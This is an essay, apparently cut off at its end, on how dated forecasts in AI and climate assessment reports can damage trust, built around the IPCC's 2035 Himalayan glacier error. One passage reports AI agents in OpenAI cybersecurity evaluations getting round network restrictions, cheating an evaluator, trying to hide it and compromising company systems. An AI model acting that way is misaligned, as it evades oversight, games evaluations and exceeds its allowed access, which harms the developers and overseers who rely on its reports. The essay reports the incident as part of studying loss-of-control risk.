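# Dated and specific predictions as credibility risks in AI risk assessments

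## Assessment reports and the kinds of statement they make about the future

In an assessment report, a mandated group of experts sums up the evidence on a question for governments. They weigh published research, without doing new studies for the report, and set out what a minister or an official can reasonably rely on. The best-known assessment reports are about climate change, and artificial intelligence has had its own since January 2025.

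Few of the people who use such a report can check it, so its value depends on trust, and predictions put that trust at more risk than descriptions do. Anyone can test a claim that gives a year. In January 2010 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC 2010) had to disown a paragraph in a 938-page volume that gave 2035 as a date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers, and critics used that paragraph to attack the whole assessment. Reports on AI now contain dates and numbers too. How much harm one of them could do depends partly on who stands behind the report, what sort of statement it is, and how it goes wrong.

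### Three bodies

The IPCC is an intergovernmental body that had 194 member countries at the time of the glacier affair. Its task is to assess the science of human-induced climate change, the likely impacts and the options for responding, while staying neutral on policy. The 2007 report had more than 450 lead authors, all volunteers, according to a note on procedures that the IPCC (2010) issued two weeks after the glacier statement. Outside experts, and then governments, reviewed the drafts. Member governments approved the summary for policymakers line by line, but accepted the long underlying chapters without line-by-line approval.

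The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, as chair. Over 100 experts contributed. A team of more than 30 wrote the report, and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback on a draft. The writers kept full discretion over the text. They covered only risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks) and used only evidence published before December 2025.

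The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, on non-military AI only, and can add shorter briefs when they choose. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. A preliminary report followed on 1 July, less than five months later. At the launch, the panel said its first comprehensive report would come in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

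When a prediction goes wrong, the largest difference between these bodies is probably who approved the text. A government that attacks an IPCC summary is attacking words its own delegates had the chance to contest. No government has approved any part of either AI report, so the experts can write faster and more freely, but they take the blame for a mistake alone. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such institutions must balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy, and that those that fail to "lose authority and wither". An embarrassment for one AI body would likely also hurt the other, because they share people. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf,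 sit on the UN panel.

### Findings, projections, forecasts and scenarios

Similarly worded statements about the future can commit their authors to quite different claims. A car on a long drive can illustrate the differences.

- A finding is a statement about what someone has observed or measured so far. The tank held 40 litres at the start, the car has gone 200 km, and the gauge now shows 24.
- A projection is a statement of what follows if a named condition holds, such as a trend continuing. If the car goes on burning 8 litres per 100 km, the tank will be empty in another 300 km.
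- A forecast is a statement that something will happen by a certain time, with or without a probability. There is a 2% chance that the car will run dry before midnight.
- A scenario is a described possible future, usually without a probability. The motorway closes, the driver takes a mountain road with no filling station, and the car stops after dark.

Suppose the driver plans to cover another 400 km before midnight but has only enough petrol for 300 km. The projection, which assumes no refuelling, has the car stopping 100 km short. The forecast has it almost certainly arriving, because the driver can buy more petrol on the way. Both can be sound. A projection may leave out anything that would break its condition, while a forecast has to account for all of it, including the filling stations, the driver's habits and the chance of a closed road. A projection is therefore much easier to defend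 than a forecast, but on its own it is less useful to a planner.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has long distinguished between these kinds of statement. In its glossary, the IPCC (2024) separates projections from predictions because projections rest on assumptions "that may or may not be realised", and it classes scenarios as neither predictions nor forecasts. But according to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a guide for users of its climate data, a projection becomes a forecast as soon as someone calls it "most likely".

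Readers also make the conversion without any such label. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, *if* the present rate of improvement continues. In *‘The science is here’*, a story on the launch, the UN's own news service, UN News, summarised the report in good faith but included this sentence among the panel's warnings without the "if". The glacier sentence also had a condition, "if the present rate continues" in the wording that The Independent quoted, but people remember it as a date. Authors who rely on a conditional clause for protection are likely to lose it in the first summary, which their own press office may write.

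### Three ways a claim can fail

A claim is unsupported if its authors lacked adequate evidence when they wrote it, whatever happens later. If a driver says the tank is half full without having looked at the gauge, his claim is unsupported even if it turns out to be right.

A forecast is missed if its date passes without the stated outcome, or if someone crosses its threshold earlier than it said. A superseded finding was fair when written, but newer evidence has since changed it, just as a gauge reading of 24 litres can be accurate when taken and out of date an hour later.

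Any of the four kinds of statement can lack support, but only a forecast can miss in the full sense. If the condition of a projection fails, the projection has told us nothing either way, and a scenario never promised anything. (Both can still look foolish, which for trust may come to much the same.)

The 2035 glacier date was an unsupported claim. The IPCC's leaders called the estimates behind it "poorly substantiated" and admitted that the drafters had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence. This came out 25 years before 2035, because people could check the source of the date without waiting to see what happened to the glaciers.

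Many claims about AI run into the other two kinds of trouble while the report containing them is still the current edition. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported an expert forecast that AI had an even chance of scoring 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning. In July, the UN panel reported a top score of 88%, perhaps on a somewhat different selection of the problems. Even odds by 2030 allow for an early arrival, but most people will consider the forecast wrong if AI reaches the milestone within months.

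Findings go out of date just as quickly as predictions, but often without harming a report's credibility. The February report gave a figure of at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and no sensible critic would fault it because the UN panel's figure for conversational AI was over a billion by July.

Loss of control is a more awkward case. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI got round network restrictions and communicated across runs meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual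 steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes these events using disclosures by both companies and an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

The incident apparently did not refute the February sentence on its own strict definition, since people did stop the activity. The UN panel uses a looser definition, under which humans have lost control once they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. In its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that halting this incident is no assurance that humans can reliably control AI agents today. Quoting the February sentence now without the September brief is misleading. The February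 writers are still hard to fault, because their evidence stopped the previous December.

### How far the glacier case carries over

The IPCC's leaders responded to its error by restating the rule that authors must review the quality and validity of each source before using it. If the drafters had followed that rule, the date would presumably not have appeared in the report. But checking sources cannot stop a forecast made by careful people with a good method from turning out wrong, or a finding that was true in December from being out of date by summer. Much of what the IPCC learned in 2010 therefore applies to only one of the three ways an AI claim can fail.

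A critic's inference is also weaker in the AI case. An unsupported claim is evidence of carelessness, so readers can reasonably wonder what else the authors failed to check. A single missed forecast, however, is weak evidence of anything. To judge forecasters, a critic would need to know their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters are wrong three times in ten when they say "70%".

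AI reports can still contain errors like the glacier one, and these may even be harder to catch. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A reviewer who traces a claim to its source may reach a company's own statement and be unable to trace it further.

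In other respects the AI case is harder. The glacier date was 28 years after the report that included it, so without the scandal over its source, the prediction would not have been tested until long after the report had fallen out of use. A forecast for 2027 in a 2026 report will be tested while officials are still citing that report and many of the same people are drafting the next edition.

If a report makes ten independent forecasts, each with a true probability of 90%, the chance that all ten come true is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Even a perfectly calibrated report of this kind will more likely than not contain at least one miss. Forecasts about AI are not independent, because most of them depend on the general pace of progress. This somewhat raises the chance that they all come true, but it also means that when progress is unexpectedly fast or slow, several forecasts fail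 at once and in the same direction.

### The choice in the 2026 Safety Report

The Safety Report has deliberately become more specific about the future, although leaving out dates and probabilities would avoid much of this exposure. In his foreword to the second edition, Bengio lists "more specific scenarios and forecasts" among the year's changes. The scenarios came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. His reason is that policymakers need to understand the range of potential outcomes despite the uncertainty. That fits what the report calls the evidence dilemma, in which governments may lock in ineffective measures by acting too early or leave people exposed by waiting for conclusive data. Telling officials only that capabilities could improve gives them little help with that choice.

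The two additions carry different risks. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 range from stalled progress, through slower and continued progress, to systems that match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks. The OECD considers all four plausible and gives no odds. As a set they can hardly fail, since they cover nearly every outcome, but for the same reason they don't help a planner choose which outcome to prepare for. A single scenario can still become dated, and the one in which rapid gains stop after 2025 already looked dated by the summer of 2026. The forecasts specify a test, a score and a year, so critics can mark them wrong if they miss.

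Seven months later, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took a different approach to loss of control. Its September brief does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe case, and adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Bengio heads both bodies, so the difference probably reflects the subject matter rather than optimism or pessimism about forecasting. Forecasters can extrapolate from past benchmark scores and have an agreed way to determine whether a forecast was right, but they have no comparable record or agreed test for severe loss of control.

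The panel has also promised to update the preliminary report through the year, and it posts new versions of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI brief at a single link, with earlier versions listed below. This works well for superseded findings, because readers can see what changed and when. It helps much less with forecasts, because issuing a new date after the old one has passed does not make the first prediction any less wrong.

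## How the year 2035 got into the 2007 climate report

The IPCC disowned a two-sentence paragraph in section 10.6.2, on the Himalayan glaciers, in the Asia chapter of its fourth assessment's volume on the impacts of climate change. Working Group II, one of the panel's three author teams, wrote that volume. IPCC (2007) described Himalayan glaciers as shrinking faster than glaciers anywhere else and stated that, at the present rate, the likelihood of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". It also gave a total area that would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. It cited one source for these claims, a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF.

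Neither the areas nor the date came from a study of Himalayan glaciers.

### From 2350 to 2035

The areas come from the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov. In a paper published in 1996 but apparently written in 1991, he estimated that all the Earth's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the year 2350. The paper appeared in *Variations of snow and ice in the past and at present*, an International Commission for Snow and Ice volume that summed up the research of 1987 to 1991. The glaciologists Kargel, Armstrong and colleagues (2009) described the estimate as rough in their presentation *Complex and shifting Himalayan glacier changes point to complex and shifting climate*.

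The prediction of total disappearance traces back to Syed Iqbal Hasnain, a glaciologist at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi who chaired the same commission's working group on the Himalaya. Kargel and colleagues point out that his unpublished 1999 report for the group gives no date for the glaciers' disappearance.

The two claims appeared together in "Glaciers Beating Retreat", an article by Mridula Chettri in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth on 30 April 1999. Chettri quoted the commission's "recent study" as giving a very high likelihood that the glaciers would disappear by 2035. She then quoted Kotlyakov, but with "the glacier" in place of his "extrapolar glaciation of the Earth" and 2035 in place of 2350.

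Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Drilling Down*, the most thorough reconstruction of the affair, found nothing like Chettri's first quotation in Hasnain's report. They suspect that she credited to the report something she thought she had heard in an interview. The timing is consistent with this. Down To Earth's companion article, *Melting into thin air*, says Hasnain's group would submit its final report in July 1999, so there was no final report to quote in April. Hasnain denies having put forward the date, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?* Both of Chettri's 2035s may come from the same slip with Kotlyakov's 2350, but the surviving documents aren't enough to tell.

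Other publications then repeated the date. Fred Pearce, a British journalist who had read Chettri's article, interviewed Hasnain by email and published the date in New Scientist on 5 June 1999. WWF cited Pearce in its 2005 report. The Indian magazine Frontline and the British newspaper The Independent both printed the sentence about disappearance as a conclusion of Hasnain's study. ENN's *Himalayan glaciers may disappear by 2035* attributed a narrower prediction to Hasnain, in which only the glaciers of the central and eastern Himalayas would disappear. Anyone who looked for confirmation of the date could have found it in several places, but could not easily have known that it probably came from one man's disputed remarks in 1999 in every case.

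### Which source the authors copied

In January 2010, most newspapers reported that the date had passed from Hasnain to New Scientist to WWF to the IPCC. Kargel and colleagues also traced the disappearance claim through WWF, and treated the area claim as a separate typing error that went back to Kotlyakov.

But the figure of 500,000 square kilometres isn't in the WWF report. Banerjee and Collins argue that the IPCC copied Down To Earth instead, and their best evidence is the table of retreating glaciers that accompanies the paragraph. The comparison below uses the IPCC's table as first published.

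| | Down To Earth, 1999 | WWF, 2005 | IPCC, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage from 500,000 to 100,000 sq km by 2035 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total retreat of each glacier, in metres | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pindari glacier, retreat per year | 135.2 m | 23 m | 135.2 m |
| Spelling of one glacier's name | Bara Shigri | Bada Shigri | Bara Shigri |

The Pindari glacier retreated 2,840 metres in the 121 years between 1845 and 1966, or about 23.5 metres a year. Somebody divided by 21 instead of 121 and got 135.2, the figure in both the IPCC's table and Chettri's. The WWF report has the correct figure, so it is very unlikely to be the source of the IPCC's error. Two people could have made the same mistake independently, but the IPCC's table also lists the same glaciers as Chettri's in the same arbitrary order, with one row added.

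The surrounding text also suggests that the section drew on Down To Earth. The IPCC report called the glaciers the source of water "for the innumerable rivers that flow across the Indo-Gangetic plains", and those exact words appear in the introduction to the magazine issue, Down To Earth's *Glaciers beating retreat*. The companion article contains three more details found in the IPCC report: the 12,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water in the Himalayan snowfields, the figure of 7.3 metres a year for the Gangotri glacier between 1842 and 1935, and the remark about population density and deforestation. The sentence about disappearance could have come from any of several publications, but the case for Down To Earth as the source of the section as a whole is very strong.

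The second draft, the last one that outside reviewers saw, did not cite the WWF report. Clair Hanson, of the IPCC's support staff, complained that the section had only one reference in that draft. The authors replied "More references added", and the WWF report was one of the two they added. In what they label speculation, Banerjee and Collins suggest that an author went looking for the origin of some unattributed notes, found a WWF report on the same subject and cited it. If they are right, a reader who followed the reference would have been checking a document that the authors had never used for the claim.

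### Checks that needed no expertise

The area figures in the disowned paragraph contradict the section's opening sentence, one paragraph earlier, which puts the Himalayan glaciers at three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometres. Banerjee and Collins use a figure of about 33,000 square kilometres, which makes the disowned paragraph's starting area 15 times too large. Even the area that was supposed to remain in 2035 is three times the glaciers' actual starting area.

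The two sentences also contradict each other, since the glaciers could not both disappear by 2035 and keep a fifth of their area that year. The report uses more confident wording for the more extreme claim. It also cites a table for the statement that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others, but the table lists only Himalayan glaciers.

A glaciologist would have had further reasons to doubt the date. Kargel and colleagues calculated that losing all the ice by 2035 would have required ice loss 25 times as fast as the estimated rate for 1960 to 1999. They also considered the Khumbu glacier, below Mount Everest, which averages about 175 metres thick. Most of its surface was sinking by around 0.4 metres a year. Even at one metre a year, most of the ice would take 175 years to disappear.

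People in the IPCC's Working Group I, which covers the physical science, knew this. The Independent noted that the group's own volume did not mention 2035. The regional chapters drew on a narrower group of people. *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reports that five of the seven regional chapters it counted had no more than one contributing author from outside the region.

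### What reviewers wrote and what the authors did

The IPCC keeps a record of review comments and the authors' replies, so the failure is unusually easy to follow. Six experts reviewed the first draft of the section, and none criticised the claim. One asked the authors to remove the glacier table but gave no reason, and they dismissed the request as an "irrelevant editorial comment".

The second draft drew twelve comments from experts and four from governments. David Saltz, an ecologist at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, saw the contradiction at once: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors noted "Missed to clarify this one" and left both sentences standing. Saltz also asked what the word "its" referred to in "its total area". They answered "glaciers" in the record and did not touch the text. (The odd singular is probably another relic of Chettri's article, where it referred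 to "the glacier".)

Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted the claim held for the very large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west, and named research suggesting that some of them were growing. The authors replied that they could not get hold of her references. Working Group I cited at least one of her suggested papers on glacier growth, as did another section of the same Asia chapter.

Banerjee and Collins compared every reply with the final text. In eight cases the authors said they had made revisions. In five of those the text was unchanged, and in another they had fixed one problem but left a second.

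Japan's government sent two comments questioning the probability of the melting. The authors replied, "Appropriate revisions and edits made". One edit added "likely" before "shrink".

IPCC reports define "likely" as a probability above 66% and "very likely" as one above 90%. They don't define "likelihood is very high", which sounds like "very likely" and also like "very high confidence", a term from a separate IPCC scale. Chettri had printed the phrase in 1999, and the IPCC authors seem to have carried it over. There is no sign that anyone estimated a probability. After Japan's query, the milder claim had a defined term, while the more extreme one kept an undefined phrase that sounded stronger. Journalists understandably missed the distinction. The Sunday Times explained the phrase as a probability above 90%, and a reporter for The New York Times misquoted it as "very likely".

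India's government was blunter in its comments on the draft summary for policymakers, calling the glacier statement "a very drastic conclusion" and asking the authors to supply a reference or delete it. The authors removed the boxes and shortened the regional statements, and the date did not appear in the final summary. A report in South Africa's Mail & Guardian carried the defence that the date was absent from the IPCC documents that get the most scrutiny. That is true, and it counts in favour of the extra scrutiny. But nobody seems to have applied India's objection to the chapter, where the claim stayed, or to the volume's Technical Summary, which repeated part of it.

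Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and a lead author in Working Group I, says he warned the IPCC about the paragraph in 2006, before publication. He told the news agency AFP that those working on the Asia chapter "did not react", in remarks carried by the BBC (2010). The evidence for this warning is his own account.

### From dismissal to correction

The date went largely unchallenged for more than two years after publication. In November 2009, India's environment ministry released *Himalayan Glaciers*, a discussion paper by the geologist V. K. Raina. The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as not peer-reviewed, although the IPCC's own source for the date had not been peer-reviewed either. He found it "totally baffling" that a man who had retired years ago should throw out established results, according to a Guardian story reposted by Climate Emergency News (2010).

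Raina's paper also contained a serious error, which made it a poor basis for a correction. He speculated that large Himalayan glaciers might still be responding to the climate of 6,000 to 15,000 years ago, and he calculated these times by dividing a glacier's length by the speed of its ice. Kargel and colleagues explain that this calculation gives the time ice takes to travel down the glacier, and that even very large mountain glaciers respond to a change in climate within several decades to a century or two.

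Criticism of the 2035 claim grew in December 2009. Ramesh (2009), India's environment minister, contrasted the claim with the findings of the country's Geological Survey in a written answer to parliament. John Nielsen-Gammon, an American climatologist, explained the problem in a blog post, for which RealClimate, a site run by climate scientists, later credited him. Kargel and colleagues prepared their slides for a NASA press conference on 14 December, and four glaciologists, including Kaser and the Canadian geographer Graham Cogley, wrote to the journal Science. Pearce revisited his old interview in an article on 13 January 2010.

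The IPCC's leaders issued their statement a week later. They admitted the lapse in procedure and defended the panel's broader conclusion about shrinking mountain ice, but did not say whether the date was wrong or whether they would correct it. The InterAcademy Council criticised them for this omission and for responding more than a month after the error had become widely known. The IPCC's leaders blamed a vacant communications post and a breakdown in contact with the disbanded author teams. On 4 February readers could still download the section with no notice of the error.

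The IPCC eventually corrected much more than the date. Its *Errata* (2013) lists nine changes to this short section, its table and its picture caption. It replaces the disowned paragraph with a statement that many Himalayan glaciers are retreating, lowers the Pindari rate to 23.5 metres, and removes the repeated claim from the Technical Summary. It also changes the 12,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water, another number that matches Down To Earth, to "several thousand". Kargel and colleagues had estimated about 3,400.

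### The InterAcademy Council review

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review of how the IPCC worked. A twelve-member committee chaired by the Princeton economist Harold Shapiro reported at the end of August. It judged the assessment process successful overall but recommended a long list of changes.

The committee used the glacier paragraph as a case study. It blamed the authors for not carefully considering Saltz's and Fowler's comments, and for being too lax in evaluating sources from outside scientific journals. It also blamed the review editors, whose job was to make sure authors dealt with criticism. These editors were not fully independent, since the leaders responsible for preparing each volume also chose them.

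Shapiro, quoted in Scientific American, wondered whether the number of comments had overwhelmed the authors, but called this "just my inference." This can be only part of the explanation, because reviewers sent 671 comments on the second draft of the Asia chapter, slightly fewer than the average of about 740 for the volume's twenty chapters.

The committee rejected the simple remedy of banning reports like WWF's. In the IPCC's previous assessment, journal articles had made up only 59% of Working Group II's references, because much useful information on local impacts appears elsewhere. Besides its rule on checking sources, the IPCC already required authors to flag reports like WWF's in the reference list. The committee searched the 2007 volumes and found few flags, so it wanted clearer guidance and stronger enforcement.

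The committee's criticism of other claims in the same volume matters at least as much here, because the fault was often vagueness rather than unsupported precision. Some statements were, like the 2035 claim, specific and poorly supported. The volume assigned "high confidence", which meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, to a statement that climate change could cut harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries by up to 50% by 2020. The committee found little evidence for this statement and remarked that "up to" arguably made it certain to come true, since a cut of any size would satisfy it.

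Other statements were too vague to refute. The authors had "very high confidence" that some future impacts of climate change would harm nearly all regions of Europe. The committee thought this might well be true but objected to giving it a probability, because doing so gives readers the impression of a substantive result where there is hardly any. It recommended assigning probabilities only to well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and asked authors to show the basis for each one.

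The 2035 claim would have failed this test for lack of evidence, but it was specific enough for Saltz, Cogley and others to show that it was wrong. They could not have disproved a vague warning of serious losses in the coming decades.

### What is happening to the ice

The threat to the Himalayan glaciers was real, and the scandal led to better estimates of it. In The Conversation article *Two-thirds of glacier ice in the Himalayas will be lost by 2100*, a glaciologist credits the error with prompting a flurry of new research, including their own. The loss in the title is a projection that assumes the world misses its climate targets.

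According to Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its “Himalayan Blunder”*, the IPCC projected in its next assessment that Himalayan glaciers would shrink by 45% by 2100 if the Earth's average surface temperature rose by 1.8°C, and by 68% if it rose by 3.7°C. Chris Field, one of that report's lead authors, said his colleagues had tried to "double check and triple check and quadruple check everything".

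More recent figures are not directly comparable because they cover the wider Hindu Kush Himalaya, which stretches across eight countries. Drawing on a UNESCO report, Krishnamurthy (2025) wrote in *In full retreat* that the region's glaciers retreated 65% faster between 2011 and 2020 than in the decade before, and that half of them could vanish in a world 2°C warmer. Kargel and colleagues expected in 2009 that many glaciers in the eastern Himalaya would be much smaller within a few decades whatever happened to emissions, because they had not yet adjusted to the warming of the late twentieth century. But even in the hotter of the IPCC's two projections, about a third of the ice remains in 2100, 65 years after the date in the 2007 report.

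## How one wrong claim lowers trust in a whole report

The 2035 date was probably wrong by more than 65 years. Most people who heard about the error in January 2010 could not check the other 937 pages of the volume, so they had to guess the quality of the rest from one bad paragraph. We can estimate how much trust a reasonable person should have withdrawn by making a few explicit, debatable assumptions. It is harder to establish how much trust people actually withdraw, but psychologists and pollsters have some evidence.

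### From one sentence to the whole report

The loss of trust starts with a sentence that people can repeat without its context. When that sentence turns out to be wrong in a way that a non-expert can see, someone who already disliked the report presents the error as typical of it, and readers who have seen nothing else of the report think less of its authors.

If any of these steps doesn't happen, the report avoids most of the damage. The same IPCC volume also gave a poorly supported warning that African harvests could fall by "up to 50%" by 2020, but the words "up to" meant that nobody could show it was wrong. Far fewer people seem to remember that warning than the glacier claim.

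A date makes a claim easy to use against its authors because everyone knows when to check it. A round number is easy to remember and looks like a guess once it turns out wrong. When a frightening claim fails, critics can say the authors exaggerated on purpose and extend that accusation to every other frightening claim in the report, whereas a wrong figure for weekly chatbot users suggests only sloppiness. A claim in the summary also reaches more readers and appears to have the backing of everyone who signed the report. Placement probably matters least of these, since critics used the glacier date even though it never reached the final summary for policymakers.

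Authors also have little control over which forecasts in their field become famous. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed a set of forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that the ones that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters did. This is only a correlation, and the hedged forecasts may have been duller in other ways. But if it holds generally, the public mostly hears the least careful forecasts in a field, and a cautious panel is likely to share the blame when those fail. Rode and Fischbeck add that people only ever observe an apocalyptic forecast when it fails. (Nobody would be around to give credit for one that came true.)

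A critic can present one person's claim as typical of a group without acting in bad faith. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, attacked people who had said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all mental work, was only a few years away. "Doomer" is a mostly dismissive word for people who think that AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Marcus has long criticized the AI industry and wants much more work on safety. He built an unpublished draft of the essay around one post by the physicist Max Tegmark, which he called "perhaps not representative of all doomers" but typical of what he had heard from many. He also quoted another writer as saying that the doomers' predictions had been wrong almost without exception. Marcus did not say how many predictions there were, how many had come due, or how many had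 come true.

### How much one miss should count

Suppose a report makes 30 independent forecasts, each with a true probability of 90%. The chance that all of them come true is 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 96%. On average, three will be wrong. A critic looking for a miss will therefore nearly always find one, however good the authors were. Even if every forecast had a true probability of 99%, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one miss.

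Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a report is careful, then hears that one of its claims was wrong and knows nothing else. If the report gave that claim a probability of 90%, she expects careful reports to get 10% of such claims wrong, and she expects careless reports to get 40% wrong. Before the miss, she would have put the probability that the report was careful and the claim wrong at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability that the report was careless and the claim wrong at 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, her trust should fall to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.04), or about 69%.

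If the authors stated the claim flatly, she assumes they were practically certain and expects careful reports to get only 1% of such claims wrong. The chance that the report is careful and the claim is wrong falls to 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and her trust falls to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.04), or about 18%.

Leaving out the probability adds little to the reader's trust if the claim comes true. Her trust rises to 93.7% without the stated probability and to 93.1% with it, a difference of about half a percentage point. If the claim turns out to be wrong, hiding the 10% doubt to sound authoritative lowers her trust by an extra 51 points.

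Nobody has measured the 40% or the 1%, and the results depend on them. If careless reports get only 20% of such claims wrong, her trust falls to 82% for the claim with a probability and to 31% for the flat claim. The gap stays large as long as readers treat flat claims as nearly certain.

A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the claim as one she picked at random, when in practice a critic picked it for her after searching the report for a failure. If she knows this, she has learned only that at least one of the thirty claims missed, which was 96% likely even for a careful report with 90% forecasts. The table shows her trust in the report under different kinds of news.

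| What the reader learns | Each claim stated as 90% likely | Each claim stated flatly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 90% |
| One claim, picked at random, missed | 69% | 18% |
| At least one of 30 claims missed | just under 90% | 70% |
| One of 30 claims missed and 29 came true | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A reader who checks every prediction in the report and finds a single miss should trust it more than she did before, because a careless report would have missed about twelve. This is a strong argument for authors to publish the scores of their own past forecasts, since critics have no reason to do it for them.

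Unlike this reader, real readers rarely ask how many claims the critic searched, and they seldom hear about the ones that came true. They may also treat related misses as separate evidence. Three independent misses of 90% forecasts would lower this reader's trust to about 12%. But if one unexpected slowdown in AI progress caused all three, she would learn little more from them than from a single miss.

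The thirty claims are also all forecasts. An unsupported claim like the one in the glacier paragraph belongs with the flat claims, because careful authors almost never print one. Readers who learned how that paragraph got through review had reason to trust the IPCC less, but much less reason to treat the paragraph as representative of the volume.

### How people react to a miss in experiments

In the calculation, a stated probability protects the authors because the reader takes it into account. Real people do this only partly. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people about a fictional volcano. A volcanologist gave a 20% likelihood that the lava would flow 3.5 km, which participants read as the number, the word "unlikely", or both. Everyone then learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km.

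An event with a 20% likelihood should happen one time in five, so the volcanologist had not said anything false. Participants in every group still lowered their ratings of the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness. Ratings fell most when the expert had said only "unlikely" and least when the expert had given only the number. In two further experiments, with 243 and 246 people and stories about floods and forest fires, a range such as 10–30% preserved the expert's credibility about as well as a single figure. In the last experiment, people who were weaker with numbers lowered their ratings more than others did. Their ratings fell by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale in the forest-fire story.

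Participants still took the danger seriously despite giving lower ratings. After the lava had gone further than expected, they leaned slightly more towards evacuating the next time, and in the flood and fire stories they offered to pay more for insurance. But the expert in these stories had understated the danger, so there is no reason to expect the same reaction when an expert warns of a disaster that never comes.

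A missed forecast in an AI report will often be of the opposite kind, where an event described as likely doesn't happen. The same team had already tested this in *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* and found no difference between words and numbers. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, got the same result with a new story and other participants. They asked 258 people to imagine acting on a financial adviser's forecast about a stock. On a measure combining three eleven-point ratings, accurate advisers averaged 6.97 and inaccurate ones 3.92. A number protected the adviser better than a word when the stock rose after the adviser had called a rise "unlikely", but "about a 70% chance" was no better than "likely" when the adviser had predicted a rise and the stock fell.

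Collins and Mandel explain this by what each phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" makes people think of the event not happening and sounds like advice not to buy, so a rise makes the adviser look foolish. "A 20% chance" keeps people thinking about a possible rise. "Likely" and "a 70% chance" both draw attention to the event happening, so both look wrong when it doesn't. The advantage of numbers reversed when the adviser called a rise unlikely and was right, because "unlikely" was the clearer warning and earned more credit.

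This suggests that adding a number to a forecast will not protect it from blame. The result does not contradict the calculation, though, because both phrases express doubt. None of these advisers said the stock would definitely rise, so the experiments do not test whether admitting doubt is better than hiding it.

In an experiment on false alarms, LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had 354 people decide each night whether to salt the roads of an imaginary town. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer gave most participants advice, and LeClerc varied how readily it recommended salting. Some participants also saw the probability of freezing. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) published the results in a journal as *The Cry Wolf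 Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights caught, out of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 18 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 16 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 12 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 7 | 2.76 |

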